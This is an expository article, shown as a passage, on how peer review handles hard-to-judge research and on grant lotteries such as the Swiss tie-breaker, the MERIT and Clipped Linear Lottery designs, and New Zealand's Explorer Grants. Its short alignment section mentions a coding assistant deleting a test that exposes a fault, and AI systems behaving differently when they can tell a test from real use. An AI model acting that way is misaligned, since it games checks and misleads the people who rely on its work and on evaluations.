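# Grant lotteries, high-risk programs and other ways to fund research that is hard to evaluate

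## Why hard-to-evaluate research loses in ordinary grant review

Research funders have to choose projects before anyone has done the work, and most of them choose by peer review. Scientists score other scientists' proposals, and the funder pays for the ones that score best. Funders award more than 95% of academic medical research money this way, according to a literature review cited in *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026).

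Critics have long argued that this way of choosing favors research whose merit and progress are easy to judge, and several funders have tried to counter that bias. Some draw lots among the proposals that pass a first review. Others let one reviewer fund a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Still others support a scientist for many years without tying the money to a project. ARPA-E, the US agency for high-risk energy research, hires technical experts for fixed terms and lets them choose what to fund. A newer approach is the focused research organization, a time-limited nonprofit team that builds one tool, dataset or method for everyone to use. These remedies address different complaints about ordinary review, so a funder can easily adopt one for a problem it doesn't have. AI alignment is a difficult case for all of them because the field has few reliable signs of success.

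### From proposal to funding line

In panel review, experts score the proposals, and the funder ranks them by combined score and funds them from the top down until the money runs out. This cutoff is called the funding line. Much of the evidence on how well this works comes from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and its standard project grant, the R01, which typically supports one defined project for up to five years.

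An R01 applicant describes the project and usually includes preliminary data, early results meant to show that the project will work. The proposal goes to a committee of scientists in the field. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) describes what happens next. Three assigned reviewers read the proposal in depth and give preliminary scores. The committee then discusses only about half of its proposals, those with the better average preliminary scores. Every eligible member scores each of these for overall impact, and the average is converted to a percentile, the share of the committee's applications that did as well or better, so lower is better. An NIH institute then decides which proposals to fund, mostly in percentile order.

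Lindner and Nakamura examined 39,337 new R01 applications from 2007 and 2008. Reviewers discussed 48% of them, and 17.4% were funded. About 95% of applications in the best ten percentiles were funded, compared with 57% of those between the 15th and 20th percentiles. Institutes also have some discretion, and about 15% of the awards went to applications that would not have been funded if institutes had strictly followed the scores.

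Suppose two laboratories ask for the same sum to study chronic pain. Laboratory A wants to test whether an approved drug lowers a known inflammation marker in mice. It has pilot results from 20 animals, a sample-size calculation, and a date by which it will know whether the marker fell. Laboratory B suspects that the marker is the wrong thing to look at, and wants to find out what distinguishes pain that persists from pain that fades. It has no pilot results because the measurement it needs doesn't exist yet. After two years of good work, it may have only a list of ideas that failed.

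Suppose proposal A has an 80% chance of a result worth 1 unit, and proposal B has a 5% chance of a result worth 40. A's expected value is 0.8 units and B's is 2. A panel could still easily rank A first, because reviewers can find much more to object to in B. This is measurability bias, the tendency to favor research more than its expected value justifies because its merit or progress is easy to judge.

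The last clause of that definition matters because A's pilot results are real evidence, and a panel that gives them weight is doing its job. If B's chance were 1% instead of 5%, B would be worth 0.4 and the panel would be right. Neither the panel nor anyone who studies it afterwards knows which figure is correct, so research on the bias has mostly used proxies such as novelty and risk.

B can also lose for two unrelated reasons. It may have drawn three harsh reviewers when another three would have loved it, which is noise. Or almost any competent reviewers may have marked it down, which is a consistent penalty. A funder can reduce noise by averaging the scores of more reviewers, but averaging doesn't reduce a penalty that reviewers share and makes it more certain to apply.

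### Noise: how much depends on who reads the proposal

Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, obtained the panel scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council in 2009. The council had funded 620 of them, or 23%. Each panel had between seven and 13 members, and a proposal was funded if its average score reached the cutoff. To test how much the results depended on who sat on the panels, Graves and colleagues resampled each proposal's scores at random, with replacement, so a harsh member's score might be counted twice and a generous member's left out. They then ranked the proposals again and repeated the process.

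Only 255 proposals (9%) stayed above the funding line in every draw, while 61% never reached it. The remaining 29% made it in some draws but not others. They included 365 of the 620 proposals that had actually received money, which is the source of the often-quoted figure that 59% of funded grants would sometimes have missed out.

A proposal counts as "sometimes" funded if it crosses the funding line in any of the draws, however rarely, so the 59% doesn't mean that a second panel would have replaced 59% of the winners. An older exercise at the US National Science Foundation, which Graves and colleagues cite, is a better guide to how much a rerun would change. Fresh reviewers looked at 75 funded and 75 unfunded proposals, and the decision changed for a quarter of them. Resampling probably understates one kind of noise, though. The members of a panel all hear the same two colleagues introduce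 each proposal, so their scores move together, and Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than their draws did.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, copied the NIH procedure, had 43 reviewers rate a common set of 25 applications, and found no agreement on quality. An application's fate seemed to depend more on its reviewer than on the research in it. According to a university news report on the work, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great* (Hamilton, 2018), each reviewer was consistent, but reviewers differed in how they turned a given number of weaknesses into a score. One reviewer might rate a proposal with four small problems as good, while another might rate it as mediocre.

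Committee discussion is supposed to reduce this disagreement. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, a set of slides by Carnes and Pier (2017) on the same project, reports agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers started at 0.08. After discussion, it rose to 0.67 within panels, but agreement between panels was −0.05, about what chance would produce.

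These results come from a narrow slice of proposals, though. The NIH had eventually funded every one of them, some at the first attempt and others after revision, as Biocompare's *Study Recommends Modified Lottery for NIH Grant Funding* points out. Reviewers who can't rank good proposals against excellent ones may still be able to spot bad ones, and over a wider range the picture does improve. Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, looked at 24,897 proposals to a large European Union program and found that raters typically sat about five points from their common average on a 100-point scale. Hesselberg and colleagues analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders and found moderate reliability, with average intraclass correlations of 0.50 to 0.65. (That statistic is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications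 themselves.)

In the Norwegian data, stable habits of particular reviewers, such as general harshness, accounted for only 3.1% of the disagreement. Much more of it was tied to particular applications (24.1%) or had no identifiable source (55.2%). Training reviewers would therefore help only a little. Adding reviewers would help more, but Hesselberg and colleagues calculate that, at the single-reviewer reliabilities common in earlier studies, a funder would need between six and 15 per application to reach the conventional standard for good reliability.

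Noise of this kind is wasteful and hard on applicants, who spent a median of 22 working days on each proposal in the Australian round. But by itself it doesn't put laboratory B at a disadvantage, because good conventional proposals are just as likely to be rejected by chance.

### A markdown that reviewers share

*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues, 2016) provides evidence of a consistent penalty from an experiment at an American medical school. The researchers worked with the school's administrators on a call for research ideas about endocrine disease, which drew 150 short proposals. They recruited 142 faculty members as evaluators, some from inside the field and some from outside it, and randomly assigned 15 proposals to each, which gave 2,130 pairings. Evaluators rated each proposal from 1 to 10 without seeing the applicants' names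 or one another's scores.

Boudreau and colleagues' cleanest finding is that experts gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own work. They measured intellectual distance by how little a proposal's topics overlapped with the evaluator's own publications. Moving from the closest evaluators to the most distant raised the score by about one point (0.86 in the strictest analysis), compared with a standard deviation of 2.6 across all scores. Evaluators were assigned to proposals at random, so this effect is causal. Boudreau and colleagues think that close experts notice more about a proposal, and that many of the additional things they notice are problems.

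The evidence on novelty is weaker because novelty can't be assigned at random, but the correlation is larger. The study measured novelty by the share of a proposal's keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the biomedical literature. The most novel proposals were associated with scores 2.67 points lower than the least novel. This estimate comes from the 689 pairings of evaluator and proposal with enough background data to control for factors such as the author's record. A little novelty was associated with higher scores, and the penalty fell almost entirely on the most novel fifth of proposals.

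Boudreau and colleagues believe that evaluators misread ideas outside the established pattern, but they concede that very novel work may really have lower average returns, in which case the penalty may not have been a mistake. They also found that scores for the most novel proposals were no more scattered than scores for the rest, so a remedy that looks for disagreement may find no enthusiastic dissenter. The stakes were modest, with $2,500 prizes and an advantage in a later competition for seed grants.

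Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied R01 grant renewals. An R01 holder can apply to renew the grant when it ends, and a laboratory may depend on the renewal. They collected 103,164 R01 funding cycles between 1980 and 2015, of which 45.2% led to a renewal, and measured the riskiness of the work in each cycle in four ways. They then compared the riskiest tenth with the safest tenth, holding constant the investigator's age, past citations and past funding, the institution's funding, the review committee and the year.

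| Measure of risk | What it captures | Renewal rate, riskiest tenth against safest |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Gap in citation rank between the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points lower |
| Disruption | Whether later work cites the grant's most disruptive paper but ignores that paper's own sources | 11.1 points lower |
| Pivoting | Share of topic combinations new to the investigator | 6.9 points lower |
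| Standing out | Share of topic combinations that no comparable grantee was pursuing | 4.0 points lower |

Some of the investigators who pivoted had announced the change of direction in their original proposal, and the NIH had approved it. They faced about as large a renewal penalty as the others.

Azoulay and Greenblatt state that their results are associations, not causal effects, and their study has other limits. They infer risk from papers the grant had already produced, so a wide gap between the best and worst papers partly reflects some weak papers, which a committee may reasonably dislike. They left out grants with no publications, which removes the clearest failures. Some investigators never applied for renewal.

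Azoulay and Greenblatt try to find out whether the penalty for risk is too large. A committee has least reason to penalize risk when it knows little about a project's potential, as with new investigators or new topics, yet on most measures the penalty was larger in those cases. Among grants that were renewed, the riskier ones generally went on to earn more citations in patents, which one wouldn't expect if reviewers had held safe and risky work to the same standard. This evidence is only suggestive, and for extreme outcomes the patent result reverses once they control for the grant's earlier productivity.

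Azoulay and Greenblatt also found that novelty raised the chance of renewal by about as much as risk lowered it, which seems to contradict the medical school experiment. But the two studies measured novelty at different stages. Boudreau and colleagues scored ideas that had not yet been carried out, while Azoulay and Greenblatt scored published results, counting a topic combination as novel if it had entered the literature within the previous three years. A novel idea that has already led to papers is no longer hard to judge. If this explains the difference, reviewers mark novelty down mainly when they cannot yet see its payoff, as measurability bias would predict. No one has tested this directly.

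Results from other countries are mostly similar. *The geography of novel and atypical research* (Ke, Pan and Mao, 2025) summarizes studies in which applicants with a record of risky work did worse at the European Research Council, and scientists whose research was novel got lower ratings from a Swiss program.

### Whether the scores predict anything

Panel scores do help predict which projects turn out well, so they are not just noise and prejudice. The strongest evidence is an analysis of more than 130,000 R01 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. According to the summary in *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (Gigerenzer, Allen and colleagues, 2025), grants with scores one standard deviation worse had 15% fewer citations, 19% fewer high-impact publications and 14% fewer follow-on patents. The association held after controlling for the applicant's past publications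 and grants, so reviewers were adding something beyond what was on the CV.

In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data but kept only the 102,740 grants at the 20th percentile or better, because current funding decisions fall in that range. Among these grants, scores explained about 1% of the variation in citations. In random pairs of one grant from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant had the better score about 54% of the time. Grants in the top two percentiles did stand out from the rest, but 17% of those with a perfect percentile of zero produced no citations.

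The two analyses are compatible, and "1% of the variation" is weaker evidence against the scores than it sounds. Citations vary so much between grants that even a useful score would explain little about any single one. The trend line that Fang and colleagues fitted falls by about 96 citations for every ten percentile points, compared with a median of roughly 128 citations per grant. Some of that slope comes from the top two percentiles, and some may come from changes in citation habits over three decades. Together, the analyses suggest that panels can identify exceptional and poor proposals, but that between the 3rd and 20th percentiles, where the funding line usually runs, their ranking is close to useless for choosing between similarly ranked proposals.

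Lindner and Nakamura object to this line of research because outcomes can be compared with scores only for funded proposals, and 97% of the funded applications in their data scored in the best 30 percentiles. Cutting off most of the range weakens any correlation. In their example, a test for trainee pilots correlated 0.64 with success in flight school across all candidates. Among the 13% with the best scores, the correlation was only 0.18, so someone who saw only that group would have thought the test had almost no predictive value.

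The few low-scoring proposals that get funded can't fill this gap in the evidence. Institute staff pick them for some special merit and often negotiate changes first, so the funded project often differs from the one the panel scored. A proper test would fund proposals at random across the whole range of scores, which no agency is keen to do. The nearest thing to such a test came when US stimulus spending briefly let the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund proposals below its usual cutoff. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, recounts that 165 of these grants showed no clear difference in citation impact per dollar from 458 grants above the cutoff. That is reassuring about the runners-up, but it isn't evidence about proposals that scored much lower.

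Citations within a few years are themselves an easy-to-judge sign of success, which creates a further difficulty for research like laboratory B's. If a panel favored measurable work, checking its choices against those citations would not reveal the bias.

### Alignment research

Alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend or value. Narrow alignment aims for a system that does bounded tasks as its user intends, such as a coding assistant that fixes a faulty program instead of deleting the test that exposes the fault. Ambitious alignment aims for a system that acts well on what people value overall, including in situations nobody spelled out in advance.

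Narrow work often gives quick feedback, because a researcher can count how often the assistant cheats before and after a change in its training. Ambitious work allows fewer such counts. People disagree about what acting well means, the systems that matter most may not exist yet, and good behavior in a test is weak evidence if the system can distinguish tests from real use. A theorist may spend years working out what to measure, which is roughly laboratory B's position. But some narrow projects are slow too, and anyone with the training can check a theorist's proof, even when nobody can say whether the theorem matters.

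### Five remedies and their targets

Most proposed remedies change how a funder turns individual judgments into decisions. *Field Experiments in the Science of Science* (Boudreau, 2026) notes that researchers have run few experiments on that step.

| Remedy | What changes | Fault it targets |
|---|---|---|
| Partial lottery | Chance decides among some of the proposals that pass a screen | Noise near the funding line |
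| Single-reviewer override (golden ticket) | One reviewer can fund a proposal the rest would reject | A penalty that most of the panel shares but one member does not |
| Long, flexible awards to individuals | The funder judges the scientist and leaves the choice of project open | The penalty on risk, changes of direction and slow results |
| Program managers with discretion | An expert chooses projects and can depart from the reviewers' scores | The penalty that comes from averaging cautious opinions |
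| Focused research organizations | A full-time team builds one defined public good | The penalty on useful work that suits neither a small grant nor a string of papers |

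## How a partial lottery selects proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers still score every proposal, and a random draw chooses only among those they leave undecided. Some schemes draw from a few proposals with nearly equal scores, and others from every proposal that passes a basic check.

### Three tiers

The common design sorts proposals into three groups by score. The funder pays for the top group, rejects the bottom group, and draws lots in the middle group, where every proposal has the same chance. A funder with 100 proposals and 20 awards might fund the best 12, reject the worst 60, and draw lots among the other 28 for the remaining eight awards, giving each a 29% chance. The Volkswagen Foundation, Germany's largest private research funder, has run a program of this kind since 2017. The foundation filters out weaker proposals, a panel picks the strongest for half of the money, and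 a lottery among the remaining proposals decides the other winners, according to Research Professional News' *As more funders experiment with awarding grants by lottery, could randomised funding*.

A funder can set the two boundaries of a partial lottery almost anywhere. Proposals below the lower boundary are screened out, and those above the upper one are funded without a draw. If there is no upper boundary, every proposal that passes the screen enters the draw. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025), in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, list the British Academy and the Health Research Council of New Zealand among the funders that do this. If both boundaries are close to the funding line, the draw is only a tie-breaker. A draw among all proposals that pass the screen can fund one that reviewers ranked in the middle, which a tie-breaker can almost never do.

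### The Swiss tie-breaker

The Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), Switzerland's main public research funder, has the best-documented tie-breaker. The SNSF first tried it on Postdoc.Mobility, a fellowship that sends junior researchers abroad for up to two years. Research Professional News' *‘Unbiased’ approach will be used if peer review and debates cannot separate* dates the trial to 2018–2020.

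*Face-to-face panel meetings versus remote evaluation of fellowship applications* (Bieri, Roser and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial's August 2019 round, which drew 134 applications. Two panel members independently scored each application on a six-point scale. Based on those scores, the SNSF funded 37 applications and rejected 30 without discussion. The remaining 67 went to panel meetings, where members ranked them and could ask for a draw if they could not decide between proposals of similar quality near the cutoff. Eight applications (6%) went into a draw and four of them won, accounting for one in 18 of the round's 72 awards.

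Bieri and colleagues also simulated a cheaper procedure with no panel meetings, in which only applications with tied scores at the funding line entered a draw. With the two panel members' scores alone, 23 applications would have entered the draw, and adding a third reviewer would have reduced that to 19. The size of a draw therefore depends partly on how coarse the scoring is, because two people using a six-point scale produce many identical averages. The two-reviewer version matched the official decision for 87% of applicants, but agreement was more likely because both procedures used the same two scores. This version would have saved about $91,000 and 31 hours of meetings over the two calls of 2019.

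Marco Bieri, a scientific officer at the SNSF, explained the reasons for the draw in *Using lotteries to allocate research funding*, an interview with Trentacosti (2021). Panels sometimes had to choose among a few proposals near the cutoff that they found virtually impossible to tell apart on the official criteria. Members may then rely on irrelevant criteria or give one criterion too much weight. Bieri also hoped that a draw would reduce unconscious bias, save evaluators' time and perhaps encourage riskier proposals.

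Staff write the proposals' numbers on slips of paper, seal each slip in an opaque capsule and draw the capsules one by one from a transparent bowl, on camera. The order of the draw is the ranking. The SNSF tells applicants in their letters if the draw decided the outcome, so those who lost learn that it would have funded them if it had had more money. According to Bieri, applicants mostly asked technical questions and none objected to the principle. Panel members had more doubts at first, and there was some concern that a draw would damage the foundation's reputation.

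In 2021 the SNSF extended the option of a draw to all its funding schemes. It now also separates scientific evaluation from the funding decision, according to its *Evaluation enhanced and standardised*. Panels evaluate the proposals. The National Research Council, the foundation's scientific decision-making body, then sets the funding line and may order a draw if the line runs through a group of proposals of equal quality.

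### Deciding which proposals are tied

During the pilot, panels used their own judgment about which proposals were too close to call. That leaves room for the same biases a draw is supposed to remove, because a panel can quietly keep a favorite out of the bowl. Heyard, Ott and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation*, proposed a statistical rule instead. They treat each score as a sum of four parts:

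score of proposal i from reviewer j = overall average + quality of i + leniency of j toward i + random error

Quality here means how far a proposal truly is above or below the average. Quality and error follow bell curves centered on zero. Leniency follows a bell curve centered on the reviewer's own habit, which is negative for a harsh reviewer and positive for a generous one. Heyard and colleagues use Bayesian methods to estimate all of this together from the panel's votes. The result is a range of plausible values for each proposal's quality, with a probability for each part of the range.

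Correcting for leniency matters most when votes are missing. If the harshest member of a panel doesn't vote on a proposal because of a conflict of interest, that proposal's simple average goes up even though the proposal is no better. In 500 simulated panels with known true rankings, ten reviewers, 50 proposals and some missing votes, the model's ranking had a mean squared error of 3.7, a useful but modest improvement over 4.3 for simple averages.

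The next step turns quality into rank. For any two proposals, the model gives a probability that one is better than the other. In the simplest case this depends on the estimated gap between them divided by the uncertainty of that gap, as Heyard and colleagues show in an appendix to the first version of their paper. If one proposal leads another by 0.2 points and the standard error of the gap is 0.4, there is still about a 31% chance that the trailing proposal is the better one. A proposal's expected rank adds up these chances:

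expected rank of i = 1 + the sum, over every other proposal k, of the probability that k is at least as good as i

If a proposal has three rivals, whose chances of being at least as good as it are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, its expected rank (where 1 is first place) is 1 plus the sum of those chances, or 2.6.

The funder then sorts proposals by expected rank and counts down the list until the money runs out. The expected rank of the last affordable proposal becomes the provisional funding line. Each proposal also has a 50% credible interval, a range that has a 50% chance of containing its true rank if the model is right. The funder funds proposals whose whole interval is on the better side of the line and rejects those whose whole interval is on the worse side. Those whose intervals cross the line go into the draw, unless there is enough money for all of them.

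Heyard and colleagues applied the rule to votes from the Postdoc.Mobility call of February 2020, in which panels discussed 79 of the 181 proposals submitted.

| Panel | Discussed | Awards available | Funded outright | In the draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 11 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Social sciences | 18 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Biology | 18 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Medicine | 14 | 7 | 5 | 4, for 2 awards |
| Science and engineering | 18 | 6 | 4 | 4, for 2 awards |

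Eight proposals would have reached a draw, or about 4% of those submitted. The share is similar in the SNSF's main project scheme. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah applied the Swiss rule to 353 proposals from April 2020. In their test, 3.7% of the proposals went to the draw, each with a 54% chance of funding, which works out at 13 proposals for seven awards.

These numbers are small partly because the SNSF uses a 50% interval, which Heyard and colleagues call a political choice, made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. A 95% interval, the usual standard in statistics, would be much wider and put more proposals in the draw. By that standard, many proposals that the Swiss rule funds or rejects outright are also uncertain. In the Australian resampling exercise, 29% of proposals were above the funding line in some resamples and below it in others. That test is looser than the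 Swiss one, but the gap between 29% and the Swiss 4% suggests that the Swiss draw covers only the closest cases.

The SNSF has kept both the Bayesian ranking and the draw, and its *Guidelines for reviewers and referees* (2025) describe each in its own section. An external review, the SNSF's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format*, found that people involved in the process worried about scores bunching at the top of the newer nine-point scale and about how many proposals entered random selection, but concluded that these concerns were unfounded.

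### Why draw at all, and MERIT's answer

Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, computer scientists at Carnegie Mellon University, raise a more basic objection to the Swiss rule. They argue that a funder that trusts the Bayesian model should pick the set of winners with the highest expected value, given the scores. A lottery over the possible sets can't do better, because its expected value is a weighted average of theirs.

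The proof is correct, but it is only a limited objection to the Swiss practice. Proposals that the model can hardly separate have nearly equal expected value, so drawing among them sacrifices very little of it. Most of the SNSF's reasons, such as shorter meetings and less room for bias, aren't about expected value. The proof does refute one popular defense of lotteries, that uncertainty about quality is itself a reason to randomize. That defense needs a further premise, which Goldberg and colleagues think is that funders shouldn't trust their probabilities. Review scales are arbitrary, reviewers' harshness is more complicated than a constant offset, and no funder has a record of true quality to check a model against.

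Their design, MERIT (Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k), needs only a quality interval for each proposal. A funder could use the proposal's lowest and highest scores, or the range of its average score when each reviewer is left out in turn. If proposal A's interval lies entirely above proposal B's, A is better. If the intervals overlap at all, the funder draws no conclusion about which is better.

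Many different rankings may fit a given set of intervals. MERIT sets each proposal's chance of selection to maximize the expected number of truly top proposals among the winners under the least favorable of those rankings. Suppose there is one award, the intervals of proposals 1 and 2 overlap, and those of proposals 3 and 4 overlap with 2's but lie entirely below 1's. Only 1 or 2 can be the best. A funder that picks either one with certainty will miss the best proposal if the other is better. Tossing a coin between them guarantees a one-half chance of picking the best proposal whichever ranking is true, and no other rule can guarantee more. The Bayesian model lacks this reason to randomize.

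MERIT also guarantees that a proposal never wins while a clearly better one loses. A lottery among all proposals that pass a screen doesn't guarantee this, because the best and worst of them have equal chances.

On the real Swiss proposals, the choice between the two methods made almost no difference. With intervals from the SNSF's own model, MERIT sent 3.4% of proposals to the draw and the Swiss rule sent 3.7%. The width of the intervals mattered more. When Goldberg and colleagues allowed every missing vote to take any value on the scale, the share in the draw rose to 26.9% under both methods. In simulations on data from two large machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, the methods sometimes differed. In the worst case, MERIT selected up to 19 percentage points more of the true top group than the Swiss rule, but MERIT is designed to maximize that worst-case measure. When scores followed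 the kind of model the SNSF assumes, the two methods did about equally well.

Under both methods, adding an award can reduce a proposal's chance of funding, an odd flaw that would be difficult to explain to an applicant. In the four-proposal example, a second award makes proposal 1 a certain winner, because at most one proposal can be better than it. The other award could belong to 2, 3 or 4, so each gets a one-third chance. Proposal 2 had a one-half chance when there was only one award. Goldberg and colleagues found the same effect in the Swiss data, where raising the budget from 89 awards to 90 cut some proposals' chances under the Swiss rule from 0.75 to 0.52. They prove that no method can always avoid this effect and also give the best worst-case guarantee.

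### When one reviewer changes one score

The three-tier design also has sharp boundaries, so a small difference in scores can matter a great deal, even though a lottery is supposed to make such differences matter less. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with eight candidates and two awards. One candidate wins outright and two others draw for the second award, each with a one-half chance. If one reviewer raises a fourth candidate's score by a point, just enough to join the tie, that candidate's chance rises from zero to one third, and the chances of the two already in the draw fall from one half to one third.

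Goldberg and colleagues took real review scores, assumed that one candidate in ten would be selected, and searched for the single one-point change that had the worst effect.

| Review data | Largest shift in one candidate's chance, MERIT | Largest shift, Swiss rule |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2025 papers | 0.31 | 0.53 |
| NeurIPS 2024 papers | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Swiss grant proposals | 0.47 | 0.92 |

Under existing designs, one reviewer changing a score by one point can move a candidate's chance of selection by more than 0.3. These are the worst cases an exhaustive search could find, so a typical change would have a much smaller effect. One point is also a bigger step on the Swiss six-point scale than on the conferences' ten-point scale. The test used leave-one-out intervals rather than the Bayesian intervals that the SNSF uses, so the 0.92 figure doesn't measure the Swiss scheme as it runs. An ordinary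 cutoff is worse than any of these designs, because a single point can move a candidate's chance from 0 to 1, but a lottery that can shift it by 0.92 removes very little of that problem.

The Clipped Linear Lottery, their alternative, replaces the steps with a slope. Each candidate has a quality score between 0 and 1, usually the average of its reviews, and the chance of selection rises in a straight line with that score:

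chance = slope × quality + intercept, with anything below 0 counted as 0 and anything above 1 counted as 1

The funder picks the slope. The intercept is then whatever number makes the chances add up to the number of awards. In Goldberg and colleagues' worked example there are four candidates, two awards, a slope of 2 and an intercept of −0.6. Quality scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 fit those numbers:

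| Quality | Times 2 | Minus 0.6 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1 |

The chances add up to 2, the number of awards. The weakest candidate is rejected, the strongest is funded, and the middle two compete for the remaining award, with a chance of 0.2 for the second and 0.8 for the third. Drawing identical capsules from a bowl would give those two equal odds, but a single random number between 0 and 1 can give them unequal ones. If the number is below 0.2, the second candidate wins, and otherwise the third does.

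Now suppose the second candidate's quality rises from 0.4 to 0.44. The intercept has to drop to −0.64 to keep the total at 2. The two middle chances become 0.24 and 0.76, so no candidate's chance changes sharply.

Goldberg and colleagues prove that this holds in general. With five reviews per candidate and a slope of 2, a one-point change on a ten-point scale can move no one's chance by more than about 0.04. A flatter slope gives more stability, but it also puts more candidates in the draw and gives weaker ones a better chance. To measure that cost, they compare the total quality of the expected winners with the total for the top scorers. For k awards and n candidates, the shortfall is never more than

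k × (1 − k/n) ÷ (4 × slope)

With 20 awards, 100 candidates and a slope of 2, the bound on the loss is 2 units of quality, out of the 20 that a perfect set of winners would be worth. A draw among all 100 candidates could lose as much as 16. Goldberg and colleagues also prove that no equally stable rule can do much better in the worst case.

The two designs protect against different failures, and a funder can't always have both protections in full. If every interval is very narrow and none overlap, MERIT's guarantee requires the funder to follow the ranking exactly, so a tiny change in score can swap a winner and a loser. Goldberg and colleagues suggest MERIT for funders that distrust the numbers on the review scale, and the Clipped Linear Lottery for those that want to limit any one reviewer's influence. They have tested both only on past or simulated reviews, so it isn't yet known whether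 applicants would accept unequal odds.

### A draw cannot undo a biased screen

All these designs start from reviewers' scores. If reviewers share a dislike of some kind of proposal, their dislike affects both the averages and the intervals, and no method of drawing lots can remove that effect.

In a hypothetical example, a funder receives 100 proposals, 20 of them unconventional, and has 20 awards. If unconventional proposals won in proportion to their numbers, they would get four awards. The funder screens the proposals, then draws all 20 winners from those that pass.

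| Pass rates, conventional and unconventional | Conventional proposals in the draw | Unconventional proposals in the draw | Each entrant's chance | Unconventional winners, on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% and 30% | 48 | 6 | 37% | 2.2 |
| 90% and 45% | 72 | 9 | 25% | 2.2 |
| 90% and 80% | 72 | 16 | 23% | 3.6 |

Under the first screen, six of the 54 proposals that enter the draw are unconventional, so on average unconventional proposals win one-ninth of the awards, or about 2.2. The draw gives all 54 the same chance, so it does not correct the screen's bias. In about one draw in 20, no unconventional proposal would win.

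The second screen passes far more proposals, but conventional ones still pass twice as often as unconventional ones, so the mix in the draw is the same. Loosening a screen raises the unconventional share only if it reduces that ratio, as the third screen does. A funder that wants more unconventional winners should look at why those proposals fail. If they fail because the screen requires preliminary data, lowering the required score but still requiring the data may achieve little. Laboratory B, the pain researchers with no pilot results, would still not reach the draw.

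Even with the first screen, a draw may be better for unconventional proposals than a ranking. The reviewers who passed only 30% of them probably also put the survivors near the bottom of the list, where a ranking would fund perhaps one or none. By ignoring the order above the screen, the draw stops the same penalty from counting twice. This benefit shrinks as the top tier grows, and in a tie-breaker like the Swiss one it almost disappears. No lottery helps people who never apply, a limit that CoARA's *Assessment lotteries* points out. (CoARA is a coalition of research organizations working to reform how they assess research.)

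A looser screen also lowers the average quality of funded proposals. Suppose that the 100 proposals have scores from 1 to 100 and that the scores measure quality perfectly. Funding the top 20 gives an average quality of 90.5. A draw among the top 54 gives 73.5 on average, and a draw among the top 88 gives 56.5, which is 17 points lower and only slightly above the 50.5 expected from a draw among all 100.

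Real scores are much less informative than that, so the loss is smaller. If each extra point of score is worth only half a point of quality, the same move lowers quality by 8.5 points, and if scores carry no information, it doesn't lower quality at all. The evidence on NIH grants suggests that the loss is close to zero when a draw covers a narrow band near the funding line, where the ranking is nearly useless. The loss grows as the screen lets in proposals that reviewers are right to reject. Wang provides some evidence from outside grant funding, using 10,625 papers that ICLR rejected between 2017 and 2024. Whether there were few extra places or many, filling them with the rejected papers that had the best average scores yielded more citations two years later than a lottery over the whole pool would have. So reviewers' average scores are informative even among rejected papers, at least when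 quality is measured by citations, and a draw with no screen ignores that information.

The loss is worth accepting if the extra unconventional awards bring enough value to offset it. In the example, going from the first screen to the third adds about 1.4 of these awards. A loss of 8.5 points per award comes to 170 points over 20 awards, so each added unconventional project would have to be worth about 120 points more than its score implies, which is more than twice the value of an average proposal. A project that is merely unusual is unlikely to be worth that much more, but one like laboratory B's could be, because its small chance of success comes with a payoff 40 times as large as a safe project's.

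## What grant lotteries have changed where they were tried

No funder has measured whether the extra unconventional projects from a lottery are worth the loss in average quality. Researchers have mostly asked easier questions about lotteries already in use, such as whether applicants accept them, who applies and how much the winners publish. Most of the evidence comes from four schemes in New Zealand, Britain, Germany and Austria, which all give fairly small grants.

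### New Zealand's Explorer Grants

The Health Research Council of New Zealand was the first major government funder to choose research projects by lottery. Its Explorer Grants pay NZ$150,000 (about US$100,000) for up to two years of work on early ideas that might transform a field. They make up about 2% of the council's spending. *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding* (Liu, Choy and colleagues, 2020) describes the procedure. Applicants submit six pages without their names. Three panel members vote on whether each idea is potentially transformative and viable, and applications with at least two yes votes enter the draw. Staff use a spreadsheet to give each of these a random number, then fund them from the smallest number up until the money runs out.

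Some accounts date the draw to 2015, but it began in 2013, when 14 applications passed the screen and then lost.

| Year | Applications | Failed the screen | Lost the draw | Won funding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 116 | 99 | 14 | 3 |
| 2014 | 24 | 18 | 2 | 4 |
| 2015 | 45 | 38 | 3 | 4 |
| 2016 | 38 | 29 | 0 | 9 |
| 2017 | 34 | 21 | 2 | 11 |
| 2018 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| 2019 | 77 | 53 | 9 | 15 |
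| Total | 394 | 308 | 30 | 56 |

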